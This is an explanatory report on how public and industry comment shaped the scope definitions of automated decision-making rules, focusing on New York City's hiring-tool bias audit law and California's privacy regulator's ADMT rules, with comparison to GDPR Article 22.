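# How industry comment shaped the scope of automated decision-making rules

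## How a draft rule is changed by public comment, and why its definitions matter

Automated decision-making rules regulate software that makes decisions about people or helps someone else make them, such as which applicants an employer interviews or who gets a loan. In the United States, agencies in New York City, California and Colorado, along with two federal agencies, have drafted rules of this kind. Each rule needs a scope definition that determines which systems, uses or firms it covers. The agencies often changed these definitions between the draft and the final text, usually after companies and their associations had asked for changes, but that sequence does not prove that the requests caused the changes. American agencies have to invite objections and consider them, so a draft that never changed would also be a sign of trouble.

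### From statute to final rule

An agency can write rules only where a law gives it the power. In November 2020, California's voters passed the California Privacy Rights Act, which created the California Privacy Protection Agency and directed it to write regulations on 22 topics. One of these, as the agency explains in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), is consumers' right to get information about a business's use of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and to opt out of it. Lawmakers often name a subject like this and leave the detail to the agency.

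Federal agencies usually make rules through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which the agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, must consider them, and then issues a final rule. The Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013) describes the steps, which begin before the draft is published. The agency first gathers information, partly through informal conversations with interested people and organisations. It may also publish an advance notice asking for views, or invite interest groups to negotiate a text. If the draft is "significant" because of its economic effects or the policy issues it raises, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs may review it. Three agencies, the consumer finance, environmental and workplace safety regulators, must also convene a small-business review panel before proposing a rule with a major impact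 on small businesses, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Basic Guide to Rulemaking and SBs* (2024).

The agency then publishes the draft with its reasons and its legal authority. Anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 60 days, though the comment period for a complex rule may last 180 days or more. The comments go into the docket, the public file of the rulemaking. The agency must base its decision on the whole record, which includes data and expert opinion as well as comments, and may not treat comments as votes. One well-documented letter can therefore in principle outweigh thousands of identical ones, which helps commenters who can pay for data and lawyers.

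If the comments persuade the agency, it can drop or change the rule. It can put minor changes, and changes that are a "logical outgrowth" of the draft, straight into the final text. For major changes, it may publish a second draft. The "logical outgrowth" test probably makes it easier to narrow a definition than to widen it, because a firm covered only by the final text can complain that it had no warning. In the final rule, the agency responds to the major criticisms and explains why it rejected the alternatives.

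The last stage is court review, where a judge can strike down a rule that goes beyond the statute or that the agency failed to justify from the record. A firm that files a detailed comment is therefore both asking for a change and recording an objection it can later raise in court.

States and cities follow the same outline, but their rules differ at each step. The table draws on the California Office of Administrative Law's *Why do agencies adopt regulations?*, the City of New York's *City Administrative Procedure Act (CAPA)* and Colorado's rulemaking statute, which Public.Law publishes as *C.R.S. Section 24-4-103*.

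| | Federal | California | New York City | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to comment | Usually 30 to 60 days | At least 45 days | At least 30 days | Public hearing at least 20 days after notice |
| Changes after comment | Second draft possible if changes are major | 15 more days for substantial changes that the notice made foreseeable, 45 for others | No new comment round for revisions based on comments | Final rule must match the subject of the notice |
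| Written explanation | Response to major criticisms | Response to every timely comment on the proposal | Statement of basis and purpose | Statement of basis and purpose |
| Review outside the agency | White House, for significant rules | Office of Administrative Law | City lawyers and the mayor's office, before the draft appears | Attorney general, then the legislature |

An agency's duty to explain its decisions matters most for tracing why a definition changed. A California agency publishes an initial statement of reasons with its draft and a final one with its rule. In the final statement, it must explain how it changed the text to accommodate each comment or why it refused. Readers can often match a company's request to the agency's reason for granting it. New York City's agencies don't have to respond to each comment, and they can rewrite a definition after the comment period without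 seeking further comment.

California agencies must also finish the rule and send in the file within one year of publishing the notice, so a long dispute over a definition puts the whole rule at risk.

### Where firms can act outside the docket

Much of the contact between firms and agencies happens before there is a draft to comment on, and state and city law encourages it. In California, an agency with a complex or very large proposal must involve the parties it would regulate, although neither the Office of Administrative Law nor a court can enforce that duty. The California Law Revision Commission reported in *Administrative Rulemaking* that some agencies did not know they could confer informally at this stage, and proposed writing that permission into law. New York City's agencies must reach out to the "discrete regulated community", if there is one, and the mayor's office examines how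 the drafters kept that community's compliance costs down.

Colorado's agencies have to set up a "representative group" of people with an interest in the rule. The definition in the Colorado Secretary of State's *C.R.S. Title 24 Government* mentions trade associations, the regulated industry, labor organisations and consumer advocates. Anyone in Colorado has five days from the notice to request a cost-benefit analysis. If the state grants the request, the agency cannot adopt the rule without completing the analysis.

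Private meetings can continue after a federal draft rule is published. The federal statute does not ban contacts outside the docket in ordinary rulemaking, according to a 2014 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure. ACUS considers these contacts valuable because people speak more candidly face to face and some firms will share sensitive information only in private. It also warns that some groups get more access than others, and that officials may rely on information nobody else has had a chance to rebut. ACUS advised agencies not to restrict contacts before the draft is published. For contacts after publication, it advised them to disclose who met whom and file a written summary of what was said. The recommendation is not binding and does not cover contacts during White House review or with members of Congress.

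Firms can also take their objections to legislators. Congress can void a federal rule by passing a resolution that the president signs. In Colorado, every new rule lapses on a fixed date in May unless the legislature passes a bill to keep it, so opponents can make the same argument again there. A docket therefore records only the minimum that firms did to shape a rule, and a firm that filed no comment may still have tried to influence it.

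### The four parts of a scope definition

Suppose a city drafts this definition: "An automated hiring tool is software that uses machine learning or statistics to replace a recruiter's judgment in decisions to interview, hire, promote or dismiss, except for spreadsheets, calculators and spam filters." Four parts of the definition determine what it covers.

"Software that uses machine learning or statistics" describes the technology. "To replace a recruiter's judgment" is the human-involvement test, which sets how much a person must do before a system falls outside the rule. The list from "interview" to "dismiss" gives the covered decisions, which are important enough to trigger the rule; California calls them "significant" and Colorado "consequential". The exclusions come at the end. A complete rule must also specify whether its duties fall on the developer (the firm that builds the system)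 or the deployer (the firm that uses it to make decisions about people).

Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* sets out criteria for judging legal definitions. A definition should not be over-inclusive, covering cases that do not need regulating given the rule's purpose, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. It should also be precise, understandable, easy to apply and flexible enough to accommodate technical change. Schuett argues that no definition of "artificial intelligence" meets these criteria, and proposes that lawmakers instead combine narrower elements: how a system works, what people use it for and what it can do. One example of a capability is making automated decisions. Schuett notes that using this criterion would exclude systems that only make suggestions while humans decide.

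These criteria can conflict. For example, a definition tied to one technique is precise but may soon be outdated. Schuett also holds that a recruiting system built on a simple statistical method poses less risk than one that learns from labelled examples. This is debatable, because a rejection based on a crude points score is just as final for the applicant. The criteria also don't settle how broad a rule should be, because whether a definition covers too much depends on the rule's purpose, and employers and job applicants may disagree about that purpose.

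The human-involvement test can change a rule's coverage more than any other part of the definition. In a hypothetical city with 100 hiring tools, 10 reject or advance applicants on their own and 90 advise a recruiter. A rule covering tools that "replace" human judgment would apply to 10 of them, while a rule covering tools that "assist or replace" it would apply to all 100. Drafters can also choose wording in between. If recruiters almost always follow the rankings from 30 of the advisory tools, a rule covering tools that replace judgment or "strongly influence" it would apply to 40, provided someone can identify those 30.

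Both sides have good reason to contest the verb in the definition, because it affects how many tools the rule covers. If an annual audit costs $10,000 per tool, employers together would pay $100,000 a year if the rule covers 10 tools and $1 million if it covers 100. If each tool screens 1,000 people a year, the rule would protect 10,000 applicants under the narrower wording and 100,000 under the broader one.

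Employers can also avoid the narrow version by telling a recruiter to click "approve" on each result. If 8 of the 10 employers with covered tools do this and the city accepts the click as human judgment, the rule covers only 2 tools, and applicants are no better off. To prevent this, drafters add words such as "meaningful" or "substantially", as California's privacy regulator did when it settled on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. These words make the rule less precise, because somebody must then decide how much attention a recruiter has to give each result.

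### Article 22, the older European model

Drafters and commenters often cite Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

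A firm may still leave the decision to software if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

Article 22 covers a broader range of technology than the invented hiring rule, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data. It also defines the covered decisions by their effects instead of listing them. But it is limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which is usually read to exclude software that only supports a human decision. In the invented city, it would therefore cover the 10 tools that decide on their own but not the 90 that support a human decision. A company that wants a narrow American rule can present this limit as the established international standard.

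The word has proved broader than it looks. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

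The judges applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. They held that the score could itself be the decision. SCHUFA produced it automatically, and according to the referring German court, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, Article 22 applies to the agency that calculates it. The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it generally does not know how the score was calculated.

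This ruling left "solely" in place but located the decision one step earlier, in the software's output. It is unclear how far the ruling extends, because it concerned a score that one company sells to another, and an employer that runs its own ranking tool is in a different position. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, also notes that the judges relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. If coverage depends on how heavily clients rely on a score, a developer may not know whether the law applies to its product. Still, a commenter who has cited Article 22 since December 2023 as proof that advisory software belongs outside the rules is leaving out this ruling.

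British law now directly addresses the token human reviewer. Under *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test has to consider how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The EU is also revising the GDPR. Its member states agreed on a negotiating position in October 2026. They will next hold talks with the other EU institutions, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

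### Influence and capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its own regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests. A company that gets a draft rule changed has influenced the rule, but it has captured the rule only if the change serves the company at the public's expense.

Industry influence is lawful, and agencies depend on it because the firms that build and use hiring software know what it does and officials often do not. If a company points out that a draft would force employers to audit their spam filters, and the agency excludes the filters, the rule improves and applicants lose nothing. If the same company persuades the agency to strike "assist" from the invented rule, the rule no longer covers ninety tools. That may spare employers a pointless expense if recruiters weigh the tools' advice, but if recruiters mostly follow it, applicants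 lose protection against what the rule was meant to address.

The two episodes look alike in the docket: a commenter asks for a change, and the next draft contains it. Telling them apart requires evidence about how people use the software and about other pressures on the agency, such as a statute that may not authorize everything in the draft or a governor worried about costs. Political scientists have studied how often business commenters get the changes they want, but a high success rate is consistent with either explanation. If the agency had to give written reasons, those are more helpful, because a reader can check whether they would justify the change even if nobody in the industry had asked for it.

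## New York City's rules on hiring tools

Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers in New York City from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool. The city council passed the bill, Int. 1894-A, on November 10, 2021, according to Seyfarth's *New York City Issues Proposed Rules* (2022). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for writing the rules.

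The audit consists mostly of comparing selection rates. In the department's worked example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%). Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.979. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. Employers and auditors commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can keep using it under this law if it publishes the figure, although other discrimination laws still apply. Because the law doesn't ban low-scoring tools, an employer outside its scope avoids only the cost of an audit and the publicity.

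### Two definitions, three texts

The council's law covers computational processes that issue a "simplified output", such as a score or a recommendation, which employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The process must derive from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The law exempts junk email filters, calculators and spreadsheets. It does not define "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" or the list of techniques, so the department had to define both. The definition of "substantially assist or replace" is the law's test for human involvement.

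The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection published a draft rule on September 23, 2022 and a second on December 23, and held a hearing after each, according to its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). City procedure did not require the second round. The department issued the final rule in April 2023, and enforcement began on July 5 instead of January 1 as first planned.

| | "Substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | "Machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" |
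|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 (2021) | No definition | No definition |
| First draft, September 2022 | The employer relies solely on the output, or weights it more than any other criterion, or uses it to "overrule or modify" conclusions drawn from other factors, including human decisions | Techniques that generate a prediction or classification, in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs, their weights and other parameters, and which developers refine through cross-validation or training and testing data |
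| Second draft, December 2022 | "Overrule or modify" becomes "overrule" | No change |
| Final rule, April 2023 | No change | The condition about cross-validation, training and testing data disappears |

Most of the narrowing in the first definition happened before anyone could comment on a draft, so comments cannot have caused it. The council had written "substantially assist", and the department's first text limited that to tools that decide alone, outweigh everything else or override (or modify) another conclusion. Proskauer's *New Proposed Rules on New York City Law*, a law firm's note to clients, observed at the time that the draft definitions narrowed some of the law's broader wording. Earlier contacts might have influenced the draft. At least two outside experts sent the department testimony in June 2022, and companies could have done the same or asked for meetings. But even without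 lobbying, the department had reason to clarify the wording, because "substantially" has to exclude some tools and employers needed to know which.

### What the first definition does to a recruiter's score

Suppose a recruiter assesses a candidate using a software-generated score out of 100, an interview and a work sample.

If a recruiter rejects everyone who scores below 70 without looking further, the employer is relying solely on the tool's output and needs an audit, even at an early stage of hiring. The final rule gives the example of a résumé-screening tool and states that the employer needs an audit even though the tool does not make the final hiring decision. The December version of the example did not include that statement. Two firms that commented in January, TruEra and the auditor ORCAA, had asked the department to confirm that the rule covered software that cuts a large pool of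 applicants to a shortlist. The new statement partly confirms this, and it makes the rule broader than many of its critics had feared.

The clause on weighting applies when the recruiter combines the three items. The tool falls within the rule if its score counts for 40% and the interview and work sample for 30% each, but outside it if the score counts for 30% and the interview for 40%. Read literally, the rule gives odd results in two cases that Data & Society, a research institute, asked about. It covers a tool whose score is weighted at 20% beside eight other factors at 10% each, but not one whose score is weighted at 49% if a single other factor makes up the remaining 51%. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) pointed out that an employer could give two automated tools equal weight and have neither audited.

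Credo AI, which sells software for complying with AI rules, wrote that very few organisations measure how much a tool's output contributes to a decision. Without that measurement, an employer can describe the weighting however it likes, and an inspector would struggle to disprove the description.

The last clause concerns conflicts between a score and a human conclusion. If a recruiter prefers one applicant after the interview and work sample, but company policy rejects her because she scored 65, the score has overruled a human conclusion and the employer needs an audit. If the score only moves her from first to third on the recruiter's list, it has modified the conclusion. The September draft covered that case, but the December draft dropped it. This mattered because scores probably change a recruiter's ranking much more often than they overrule the recruiter's choice.

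The December draft also narrowed the definition of "screening", which had covered any decision about whether "someone" should advance. The new definition covered only decisions about people who had applied for a specific position or were up for promotion. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, objected that this more explicitly excluded software that chooses who sees a job advertisement. The final rule kept the change.

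### Who asked for what

*Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) contains the letters on the department's second draft. The table compares the main requests on the two definitions with the final text.

| Request, January 2023 | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only sole reliance on a score, and exempt automated résumé searches | US Chamber of Commerce | Refused |
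| Cover a score only if it counts "substantially more" than any other criterion | TechNet (technology companies); the law firm Gibson Dunn, for an unnamed client | Refused |
| Exempt scheduling tools, skills screening and personality assessments | SHRM (human resources managers) | Refused |
| Omit or clarify the clause on weighting | Retail Council of New York State | Refused |
| Keep the December wording | Workday (human resources software) | Granted |
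| Restore "or modify" | Sanford Heisler Sharp (a law firm for workers); TruEra (AI testing software) | Refused |
| Return to the council's own wording or something close to it | CDT, NYCLU, Data & Society, BABL AI (an auditor) | Refused |
| Close the gap left by the cross-validation condition | HireVue (video interviews and assessments); Fred Oswald, a psychologist at Rice University | Granted |
| Delete the definition of machine learning and the rest altogether | BABL AI; ForHumanity (a nonprofit that writes audit criteria); Merve Hickok, an AI ethics consultant | Granted only as to cross-validation |
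| Exclude techniques in which people choose the inputs and weights | Joseph Abraham, writing in a personal capacity | Refused |

The second round of comments did not change the human-involvement test. About eighteen submissions wanted the definition broader and about six wanted it narrower. The imbalance proves little, because comments are not votes, but the department did keep the definition despite sustained opposition, including from two council members. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, feared the department was "gutting much of the original intent" of the law. Selvena Brooks-Powers, who had voted for the law, said that people always play some part in hiring and that a strict reading would give employers a loophole.

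BABL AI and ORCAA, two of the other critics, sell audits and would gain customers from a broad definition. That is a reason to discount BABL AI's statement that tools meeting the December definition were "extremely rare", though Data & Society, which sells no audits, had the same "strong suspicion".

The deletion of "or modify" is harder to trace. The department said it had changed the definition "to ensure greater focus" after comments on the first draft, but did not say whose comments. In letters from the department's January collection, Workday, Gibson Dunn's client and BSA, a software industry association that counts Workday among its members, welcomed the deletion or the refined definition. ADP, a payroll company, had already praised the earlier September text in October for limiting the law to cases where the tool is "the primary factor". A coalition of civil rights and community groups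 alleged that business interests had pressed regulators for "an extremely narrow definition". The January letters show that industry liked the edit, but they do not establish that industry caused it.

SAP, another software company, asked the city to limit its definition to tools that operate with "limited human intervention". In support, it listed Article 22 of the EU's GDPR among the models the city should follow.

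### The definition that widened

Under both drafts, a tool fell within the law only if its developer had refined it through cross-validation or by using training and testing data. In cross-validation, the developer repeatedly holds back part of the data, fits a statistical model to the rest, and checks how well it predicts the part held back. HireVue and Oswald both pointed out that cross-validation is good practice but optional, so a vendor that skipped it could avoid the law.

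The department deleted it to expand the definition's scope, according to the notice of adoption. The drafts therefore both narrowed and widened the scope, and a vendor helped bring about the expansion. HireVue may have had a commercial motive as well as a public-spirited one, because a company that validates its models gains nothing from an exemption for rivals that don't.

Mike Fetzer, by contrast, sought a narrower scope in a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's online docket, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The comment asked the department to strike "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" and keep only machine learning and AI. The terms Fetzer objected to come from the council's law, which an agency cannot rewrite, and they stayed.

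The wider definition still has a large gap. It covers a tool only if a computer at least partly identifies the inputs and their weights. If a human resources manager assigns ten points for a degree and two for each year of experience, and software adds up the points and rejects everyone below thirty, the tool needs no audit because a person chose the inputs and weights, even though the employer relies solely on the result. Credo AI gave a similar example, a tool that counts matching keywords in a résumé and a job description. Data & Society proposed deleting this condition or making it an alternative to the others, arguing that only the measured bias matters, not how a developer built the tool. The department kept the condition as a requirement. It refused Abraham's explicit exemption for techniques in which people set the weights, but the condition has much the same effect.

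A tool must also meet both definitions. The broader list of techniques therefore brought in more kinds of software only where the employer already gave the output decisive weight, not where a score merely informs a recruiter.

Industry lost outright on the separate question of who may carry out the audit. The September draft let a company's own staff do it if they had not built or used the tool, but the December draft required an outside auditor. ADP, BSA, Workday, SAP, TechNet, SHRM, the US Chamber, the job site Indeed and the Partnership for New York City, which represents large employers, all objected, and the department kept the requirement. It did make a smaller change after several commenters warned that tiny samples would give misleading results, allowing auditors to exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data from the impact ratios.

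### What employers published

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) was the first large check on compliance. In the study, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, looking for the audit summary and the notice to candidates. They found audits from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices from 13. One of the researchers, Jacob Metcalf, had signed Data & Society's letter against the narrow definition, so the team was not neutral about the rule, but anyone could check its count because the web pages were public.

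The low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer may use no automated tool, or it may have concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the definition doesn't cover the tool it uses, and it need not disclose that conclusion. A missing notice is even weaker evidence of a violation, because the rule lets employers notify candidates by post or email instead of on their websites. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one in breach.

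Nearly all the audits in the study reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have published nothing, either because they decided the law didn't cover them or because they stopped using the tool. The study's data don't show which explanation is right, but the second is a serious possibility because each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

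The 18 audits refute the most pessimistic forecast, which came from the founder and a former policy researcher of pymetrics, a company that made hiring assessments. They had told the department that if the rule covered only tools that replaced or overrode human review, "there will be no bias audits conducted in New York City". However, a cautious employer may have published an audit without being sure that it had to.

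*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit of the department by the Office of the New York State Comptroller, found that the department relied on complaints and had received only two about hiring tools. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls about such tools to 311, the city's helpline, were misdirected. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases.

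Complaints were always a poor basis for enforcing this law. An applicant usually learns from the employer's notice that software has scored her, so if the employer sends no notice, the person most likely to complain probably won't know that software was used.

### Narrow definition or weak enforcement

Weak enforcement and the department's narrow definition could both explain why so few audits appeared, and the 391-employer study does not show how much each contributed. Nobody has published the real numbers, but suppose 200 of those employers score applicants with software and 40 rely on the scores heavily enough to meet the definition. Perfect enforcement would then have produced 40 audits instead of 18, while a definition covering every scored applicant would have required 200. Enforcement would account for 22 missing audits and the definition for 160. If 150 of the 200 employers met the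 definition, enforcement would account for 132 and the definition for 50.

Each cause has separate evidence. The Comptroller's comparison isolates the effect of enforcement fairly well, because the city and the state applied the same rule to the same 32 companies and the state found far more potential breaches. But confirming the state's 17 cases would require knowing how each company used its software.

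The best evidence of the definition's effect comes from before enforcement began. In January 2023 the New York Staffing Association told the department that several software suppliers were already saying that their products were not covered and needed no audit. It asked the department to let employers rely on the suppliers' word. ForHumanity reported that suppliers were already using the draft's wording to avoid the law. Suppliers made these decisions six months before inspections could begin, so lax inspection cannot explain them. Advocates in California later drew on New York's experience when their state's definition was in dispute.

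The definition also makes the law harder to enforce, because few employers measure how much a score counts. In its January letter, BSA asked whether a company would have to produce records showing that its users did not rely solely on a score. It said it took the answer to be no, because the draft did not mention such records. The final definition did not add that requirement. More inspectors and a working helpline would catch employers that plainly rely on a score and publish nothing, but they would do little about an employer that says the score was one of several factors and has kept no record of how it decided.

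## California's privacy rules: how the definition of automated decisionmaking narrowed

California voters directed the state's new privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), to issue rules on access and opt-out rights for "automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling", but did not define the technology. While New York City's regulator had to interpret the council's phrase "substantially assist or replace", the CPPA had to write its own definition, and it changed the key verb twice between 2023 and 2025.

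The verb in the definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) helps determine which software the rules cover. A business that uses ADMT for a significant decision, such as hiring, must assess the privacy risks, notify people beforehand, let them opt out (with exceptions) and explain on request how the technology worked in their case. If the software falls outside the definition, the ADMT rules impose none of these duties, and a job applicant may never learn that software scored her.

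### Three texts

In 2023, before the formal rulemaking began, the agency proposed to cover any system that "in whole or in part" facilitates human decision-making, according to the National Law Review. Read literally, that definition would cover a spreadsheet that a manager glances at before awarding a promotion.

The formal proposal of November 22, 2024 was narrower. It covered technology that uses computation to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Software substantially facilitated a decision if its output was "a key factor" in it, for example if a reviewer treated a score as a primary factor. In the agency's other examples, a business used automated decisionmaking technology if it ran a spreadsheet regression on its best managers' data and then promoted junior staff who shared their traits, but not if a manager used a spreadsheet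 to total the marks that colleagues gave each employee.

The agency defended the breadth of this text. It argued that people can be harmed when a human decision-maker relies heavily on software, and that software that is a key factor in a decision helps determine it.

As in New York, part of the narrowing came before the formal comment period. In California, there are some signs of outside influence at that stage. The agency had invited preliminary comments, and CTA, the consumer electronics industry's trade association, asked for rules "narrowly tailored" to spare small and medium-sized firms. The agency said it wrote the spreadsheet examples to address feedback from the preliminary stage. It did not explain in the same passage why it had changed "in whole or in part" to "substantially".

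The agency extended the comment period on the November text to February 19, 2025, because of the Los Angeles wildfires. On May 9 it published a revision, which covers technology that "uses computation to replace human decision making or substantially replace human decision making". It accepted comments on the revision until June 2, and its board adopted the rules on July 24. *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner, 2025), written for the clients of the authors' law firm, reports that the vote was unanimous. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the requirements for automated decisionmaking technology, so there is no enforcement record yet.

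Applied to an employer that scores job applicants with software, the three texts work out roughly like this:

| How the employer uses the score | 2023 draft | November 2024 proposal | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software rejects low scorers and nobody looks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A clerk clicks "approve" on every result without opening the file | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A trained recruiter reads each file and can overrule the score, but gives it more weight than anything else | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
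| The same recruiter treats the score as one minor item | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The third row is where the 2025 revision made its difference, and most of the argument was about employers like that one.

### What counts as human involvement

The agency defined "substantially replace" as using the technology's output to make a decision "without human involvement", although the phrase itself suggests a matter of degree. Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

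A business has to meet all three conditions. It fails the first if a shop manager receives a score of 72 without knowing what it measures. It fails the second if a recruiter understands the score but confirms 300 rejections in an hour without opening a file. It fails the third if company policy requires the recruiter to follow the score whatever the file contains. In each case the software counts as having substantially replaced human decision-making, even though a person signed off on every result. A business therefore can't avoid the definition simply by telling a recruiter to click "approve".

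California's definition is narrower than New York's when a person reviews the software's output, but much broader in the software it covers. New York's rule covers a score that outweighs every other criterion, even if a recruiter reviews it properly and makes the final choice. California's rule does not cover the score in that case. New York doesn't require an employer to audit a points system if a manager chose the points. In California, the employer is using ADMT if the total alone decides whom it rejects, even if a manager chose the points and the software is an ordinary spreadsheet. The agency excluded calculators, spreadsheets and similar tools only if they do not replace human decision-making.

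Compliance with the California test may also be easier to check than compliance with New York's test of weight. An inspector could ask what training the reviewers had, whether they opened the files and whether any of them had ever reversed a result. But none of the three conditions requires a business to keep records, and a business can meet all three with reviewers who agree with the software every time.

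### The case for narrowing

The California Chamber of Commerce, whose members account for about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs, made the fullest business argument. In *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), a letter dated February 18, CalChamber asked the agency to limit the opt-out to significant decisions made "without human involvement" that also posed a significant risk to privacy.

CalChamber argued mainly on legal grounds. Voters had authorised rules on automated decision-making, so it said the rules should cover only technology that is automated and makes a decision, not software that only supports one. It gave the example of a program that spots missing parts of a benefits application so that a case manager can ask for them. The example illustrates the principle well but is a weak objection to the November text, because an alert about a missing page is hardly a key factor in whether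 somebody receives benefits.

CalChamber went further on the word "automated", arguing that a decision is not automated if a human has "the capability to overturn" it. It noted that the draft allowed businesses to refuse an opt-out if they offered an appeal to a human. But somebody in a company can overturn almost any decision, so a definition based on that capability would cover almost nothing. An appeal also requires a decision that the software has already made.

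The statute contains a better answer to the legal argument than the agency usually gave. It includes "profiling" in ADMT and defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates or predicts such things as a person's health or performance at work. Since a prediction is not a decision, it is hard to maintain that the text voters approved excludes everything that merely informs a human. CalChamber read "profiling" differently, arguing that the law created no right to opt out of ADMT beyond existing rights such as the one over sensitive personal information, and that profiling belonged there because the two categories overlap.

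CalChamber also objected that the legislature had considered and dropped bills on the same subject, including AB 2930 on automated tools in consequential decisions, and that five unelected board members should not enact measures that legislators had not passed. The objection has merit as a point about who should make policy, but it is weak as a reading of the statute because a bill that failed in 2024 is poor evidence of what voters authorised in 2020.

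Other commenters objected to the definition's breadth. Jung (2025), in *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations*, wrote for the think tank TechFreedom that the definition covered "virtually all software". CalChamber called the exclusion for calculators and spellcheckers circular, because it applied only when a business was not using them as ADMT. The exclusion is circular, but the condition has a purpose. If spreadsheets were always exempt, a business could avoid the rules by moving its automatic rejections into a spreadsheet. The agency kept the condition in the final text.

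The complaint about vagueness had more merit. Several business letters pointed out that there is no agreed way to measure how much one factor weighs in a person's decision, a problem New York's employers had already faced. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Submits Comments to the California Privacy Protection Agency on Proposed Rulemaking* makes a more moderate request than some businesses did, that the agency clarify "substantially facilitate" and concentrate on the highest-risk uses. Those businesses wanted the phrase deleted, so that the rules would cover only technology that replaces human decision-making.

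The remaining argument for narrowing the definition was consistency with other laws. The ballot measure favours compatibility with privacy laws elsewhere, to the extent that this advances both consumer privacy and business compliance. One business-side list named eleven states whose opt-out rights cover only "solely" automated decisions. Other states' laws are less clear. Virginia's, for example, lets people opt out of profiling "in furtherance of" important decisions and does not say "solely". A definition that matches other states' laws makes compliance easier, but the two sides disputed whether it meets the ballot measure's other condition, advancing consumer privacy.

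There is less evidence that two of the large technology associations shaped this definition. CCIA, which represents computer and internet companies, argued that the rules should cover consumer-facing uses and leave out "back-end internal operations," but it made that argument about AI training. The Business Software Alliance, the BSA of the New York letters, counts Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce among its members. In its *Comments on Revised Proposed Regulations* (2025), filed on June 2, it thanked the agency for "a more workable threshold" and urged it to keep the change. The letter is good evidence that software companies liked the new definition, but not that they had asked for it.

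Consumer and labour groups had argued for a broad definition from the start. Gedye, Higginbotham and colleagues (2025) opened their February comment for Consumer Reports with the high-stakes decisions that companies make "with the help of" automated systems, the category that businesses wanted to remove. Organisations of app-based drivers asked the agency to expand the definition, and described drivers whose accounts were deactivated without explanation. The final text still covers deactivations that no person reviews, but it excludes those where an employee looks into the case, understands the software's output and has the power to reinstate the driver, however much that employee relied on the software.

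### A European term of art?

Some businesses argued that "automated decisionmaking" is a term of art from European privacy law, where it means a decision "based solely on automated processing", and that California's voters had adopted that meaning along with the phrase.

The business reading, in which "automated" means solely automated, has some support. Like the GDPR, the California statute mentions profiling alongside automated decision-making and requires "meaningful information about the logic involved". Its drafters had almost certainly read the European text, but they did not copy the word "solely". The GDPR's drafters evidently thought they needed that word to limit the right in Article 22, which they would not have if "automated" already implied it. A defender of the business reading can reply that Article 22's heading uses "automated individual decision-making" as a label for just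 these solely automated decisions. The wording alone does not settle the matter.

The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 considerably weakens businesses' reading of Article 22, because it treated a credit score as the decision itself where lenders drew strongly on it. European law therefore already covered some scores that a separate firm's staff used to make decisions when the CPPA published its proposal in November 2024. The agency's example of a human reviewer who treats a score as a primary factor was closer to that ruling than the letters citing Article 22 suggested.

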